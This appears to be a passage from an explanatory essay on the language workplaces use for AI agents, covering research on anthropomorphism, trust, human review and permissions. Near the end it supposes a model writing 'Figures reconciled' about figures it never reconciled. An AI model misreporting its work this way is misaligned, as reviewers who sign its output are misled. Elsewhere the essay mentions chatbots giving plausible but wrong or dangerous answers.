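### The case for tool language

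Someone who drafts a document with a tool is clearly the document's author. Wiles and colleagues argue that approving it feels like signing her own work, which encourages her to check it. They cite earlier research in which people examined evidence more closely when they expected others to evaluate their judgement. Calling an AI agent an "employee" weakens that sense of authorship and suggests remedies that don't exist, such as withholding the agent's bonus.

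Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) add in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that phrases such as "the AI decided" draw attention away from the people who bought, configured and deployed the system. They propose calling agents "agentic tools", meaning systems that act with some independence towards goals that people have set. This is more informative than "tool", which doesn't suggest that an agent may act before anyone has read its output. But the term may not settle who gets the blame, since Carro and Lagnado's participants readily blamed a component called an "agentic tool".

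Another argument is that people trust a personified agent too much. In Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse*, Jenna Young of the consultancy sees "a huge danger in saying AI is an employee" because people assume such an agent is well informed and capable. But Freire and colleagues describe a study in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. Seeming competent may therefore matter more than seeming human, though the study doesn't show that either belief affected whether people took the advice.

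The organisational-chart experiment, the most direct test of the two labels, favoured tool language only at companies that already listed agents on their charts. The survey that preceded it also gives tool language some support, because managers whose leaders called AI a tool tended to favour adopting it, without the greater worry about their jobs that accompanied employee language. Krass reports that one manager told the researchers that putting AI on the chart would make people feel "easily replaced by AI". The survey findings are correlations, and a company that calls AI a tool may also have no plans to replace anyone with it, which could explain why its managers worry less.

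### A different role for each task

Tool language can also make people overconfident, according to Maitret and Avery's *Why thinking of AI as a “partner” can be counterproductive* (2024), an essay published by the consultancy SYPartners. They argue that "tool" implies complete human control and so may hide how AI differs from earlier technology, while "partner" implies equality, although people set the model's goals. They concede that no metaphor is perfect but prefer "assistant", because anyone with an assistant has to learn the assistant's strengths, set limits and check in regularly.

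In a 2011 experiment, people who read that crime was a "beast" preying on a city were more likely to suggest more policing, while those who read that it was a "virus" were more likely to suggest reforms such as reducing poverty. This supports the idea that a metaphor can influence opinions about policy, but the experiment did not test how people check documents.

If every comparison leaves something out, a workplace could choose a different one for each task. Nielsen's advice to use the model sometimes as a coworker and sometimes as a coach comes close to this, and the designers interviewed by Vishwarupe and colleagues accepted a "teammate" for brainstorming. Similarly, Freire and colleagues argue that human-like features that make a product easier to use may be harmless when little is at stake but are riskier in medicine or education, where users may rely on the system more heavily.

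The finance manager could treat the model as a colleague while she thinks of questions for the supplier, then as a tool when it drafts the memo she has to sign. But both can happen in the same conversation, and a guess about savings from the first half can become the opening sentence of the memo. She would need a definite point at which the role changes, such as when she asks for a document that somebody will approve. The idea is sensible, but the sources that support it offer examples, not measurements of whether people who switch roles find more errors.

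### What technology workers do about humanlike AI

Much of what makes a model seem human is its writing, which stays the same whatever a company calls it. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven online focus groups held in October and November 2023 with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, product managers, designers, writers, policy analysts and communications staff. The researchers, who work at Google, deliberately didn't define "humanlike", and participants applied the word to conversation, fluent prose, jokes and a self-driving car.

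The researchers identified six hazards in the discussions:

- extra work in managing the technology
- misplaced trust
- fake content that people take for real
- worse experiences for users and weaker human relationships
- gaps in people's knowledge of AI
- the replacement of workers

Misplaced trust matters most for review. A content manager found a chatbot easy to use because it "just answers like a person", but said this also makes its errors harder to notice. It had suggested an article on cleaning a microwave's filter, which sounded reasonable, but the manager said those filters have to be thrown away. An engineer who was given a Linux command that would have been "horribly dangerous" to run thought the chatbot's human manner was misleading. Calling the chatbot a tool wouldn't have made either answer look less plausible.

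People in different jobs noticed different hazards. Of 35 remarks about fraud and abuse, 27 came from policy workers, while writers and communications staff talked most about factual errors. Díaz and colleagues point out that engineers usually design the tests for AI systems, so those tests may miss problems that worry other staff.

The participants had little guidance and dealt with the hazards however they could. One engineer still used the programming forums Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange for "99%" of error tracking because they seemed more trustworthy. A technical writer described fact-checking AI output as a new job qualification. A communications worker relied on a quality-control team but noted that not everyone has time to check. Someone in public relations had been pressing for a company policy but still had none. A policy analyst rewrote procedures almost weekly. Some participants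 avoided what they called "beta tech" at work.

These accounts describe what people did when many companies had just started using generative models, and employers may have better policies now. Díaz and colleagues also argue against removing every humanlike feature, partly because people benefit from making requests in ordinary language. They recommend that developers specify which feature they mean and measure whether it causes harm.

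### Does human-like language change people's opinions?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of wording more directly. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, into two versions each with the same content. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", which the other version replaces with "the mechanisms behind them".

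The researchers recruited people online in the United States between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read an edited set of articles, and 97 read unedited articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was for harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also gave their views on losing control of AI, replacing human workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

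Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be if the wording had no effect with how likely they would be if it had one. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three responsibility rankings. It was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI would match human teachers.

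Readers of the catastrophic-risk articles became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so the experiment could detect a change after one reading. But even these articles didn't appear to affect how much responsibility people assigned to users or developers. Perhaps hardly any short text would change those rankings, which makes the lack of an effect from wording less informative.

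The participants also read about AI for less than an hour and didn't supervise a model or check its work. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have a larger effect. Someone who hears about "our AI teammate" every day for two years may respond differently, as perhaps the managers with agents on their charts did.

### A coding assistant that writes impersonally

A company can also change how the model refers to itself. Miller (2026) argues in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* that "I've fixed the bug" implies that the assistant has checked its fix, while "Applied patch to line 42" prompts the developer to check it. Miller wrote seven rules that a developer can add to a coding assistant's configuration file. The table shows an example of each rule and the number of matching words and phrases that a program found in the assistant's answers.

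| What the rule removes | Usual wording | Impersonal wording | Count without rules | Count with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | "Let me read the file." | "Reading the file." | 735 | 1 |
| Emotion | "Unfortunately, the test fails." | "The test fails." | 119 | 0 |
| Hedging | "It seems like it might be." | "Unverified." | 116 | 23 |
| Preferences | "It would be better to use a hash map." | "Hash map: O(1) lookup. Array: O(n)." | 3 | 1 |
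| References to earlier conversation | "As mentioned earlier, the config needs updating." | "The config requires tls_cert_path." | 4 | 6 |
| Conversational phrasing | "So the issue is that the parser can't handle nesting." | "Parser fails at depth > 3." | 178 | 2 |
| Greetings and pleasantries | "Happy to help with your code review!" | "Reading the diff." | 78 | 0 |

The counts come from 780 short conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 about 30 programming tasks, and half of the conversations included the rules. With the rules, the total fell from 1,233 matches to 33, and some of those 33 were false alarms, such as "could be shorter" in a description of code. The result shows that the model can follow the rules, a fairly modest finding because the program counted much of what the rules had forbidden.

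Miller didn't test the rules on users, so we don't know whether developers would check impersonal output more carefully. Miller calls this the most pressing open question and suggests measuring how often people verify the output and how quickly they find errors. The experiment also didn't evaluate the quality of the answers, which became 49% shorter. Some of the missing text was presumably chatter, but some may have been useful explanations or warnings.

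Other research on how chatbots present themselves has had mixed results. Freire and colleagues describe one experiment in which a chatbot with a human name and an informal style seemed more human to users, and another in which replacing "the system" with "I" made no overall difference. Impersonal wording can also mislead as much as friendly wording. A model that hasn't reconciled the figures misleads the finance manager whether it writes "Figures reconciled" or "I've reconciled the figures".

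### Owners and review standards

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a human owner who is ultimately responsible for its work, but they didn't test this. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, which relays an argument from Harvard Business Review, notes that when an agent makes a bad decision, responsibility might lie with the developer, the business unit, the IT department or risk management. Without a defined owner, people tend to start overseeing the agent only after something has gone wrong.

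Naming an owner may achieve little if she doesn't use her authority. The managers in the organisational-chart experiment were all asked to sign off the documents themselves and still missed most of the errors, although no real budget depended on their review. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* recommends logging each time someone disagrees with the AI, and protecting people who overrule it from social pressure. If an owner has approved 500 recommendations and rejected none, either the agent is excellent or she has only formal authority. The company can't tell which from the log alone, but it can see where to look. Keeping a log could also encourage people to make a few token objections.

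A company could also apply the same review standard to all work, whoever or whatever drafted it. For example, someone would have to compare every claim about cost with the table, whether the draft came from Alex, ALEX-3 or a spreadsheet. Wiles and colleagues also recommend review standards, but they didn't give any of the managers in their study one to follow. BCG summarises the team's broader advice as redesigning workflows to pair AI output with human judgement, which is too general to test.

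The shared standard should probably be a minimum, because models and people make different mistakes. A lawyer may reasonably trust an experienced associate not to invent a case, but she has to look up every case that a model cites. The experiment with security warnings that Bappy and colleagues cite suggests that reminding reviewers of a particular danger can help, but a full review standard would cover many types of error.

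### Second reviews and narrower tasks

The organisational-chart experiment provides figures for only one of these arrangements, limits on second reviews. Krass reports that 98% of the control group asked for another review when there was no penalty for asking, but only 45% did when a request could lead to one. A penalty therefore seems to discourage requests, although the researchers asked the same people both questions and, in the second, also offered a reward for justified requests.

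Many of the managers who stopped asking for a second review had probably missed enough errors to need one, so fewer requests don't mean better reviews. Wiles and colleagues have a narrower aim than reducing requests. They want standards that prevent managers from substituting a second review for their own effort. To that end, a company could ask anyone who passes on a document to list what they have checked and what they are unsure about. The list would take a few minutes to write and would show the next reader where to start, but this idea is untested.

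The last arrangement is to give the agent less to do. SmartBrief's *The AI management advantage will decide the next productivity race* argues that a manager who gives an agent access to files, email or customer systems has delegated authority as well as a task. The manager therefore needs to set permissions, keep logs and decide when the agent must refer a decision to a person. People Managing People similarly recommends sorting decisions by whether the company can reverse them.

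How people specify a task may also affect their conduct. People Managing People, discussing research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people become much less honest when they give an AI a goal and let it choose the method. This is a reason to specify the method for sensitive work, but the finding concerns dishonesty, not overlooked errors. Some designers and developers interviewed by Vishwarupe and colleagues said that narrowing a model's task made it clearer who was in control, though nobody measured whether they then found more mistakes.

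Software can enforce permissions even when the reviewer is tired or careless, which is an advantage over the other arrangements. If an agent can draft the budget memo but can't sign the contract or send anything to the supplier, a false claim about savings does no harm until somebody approves it. This gives the finance manager a chance to find the error, but she still has to compare the claim with the table.
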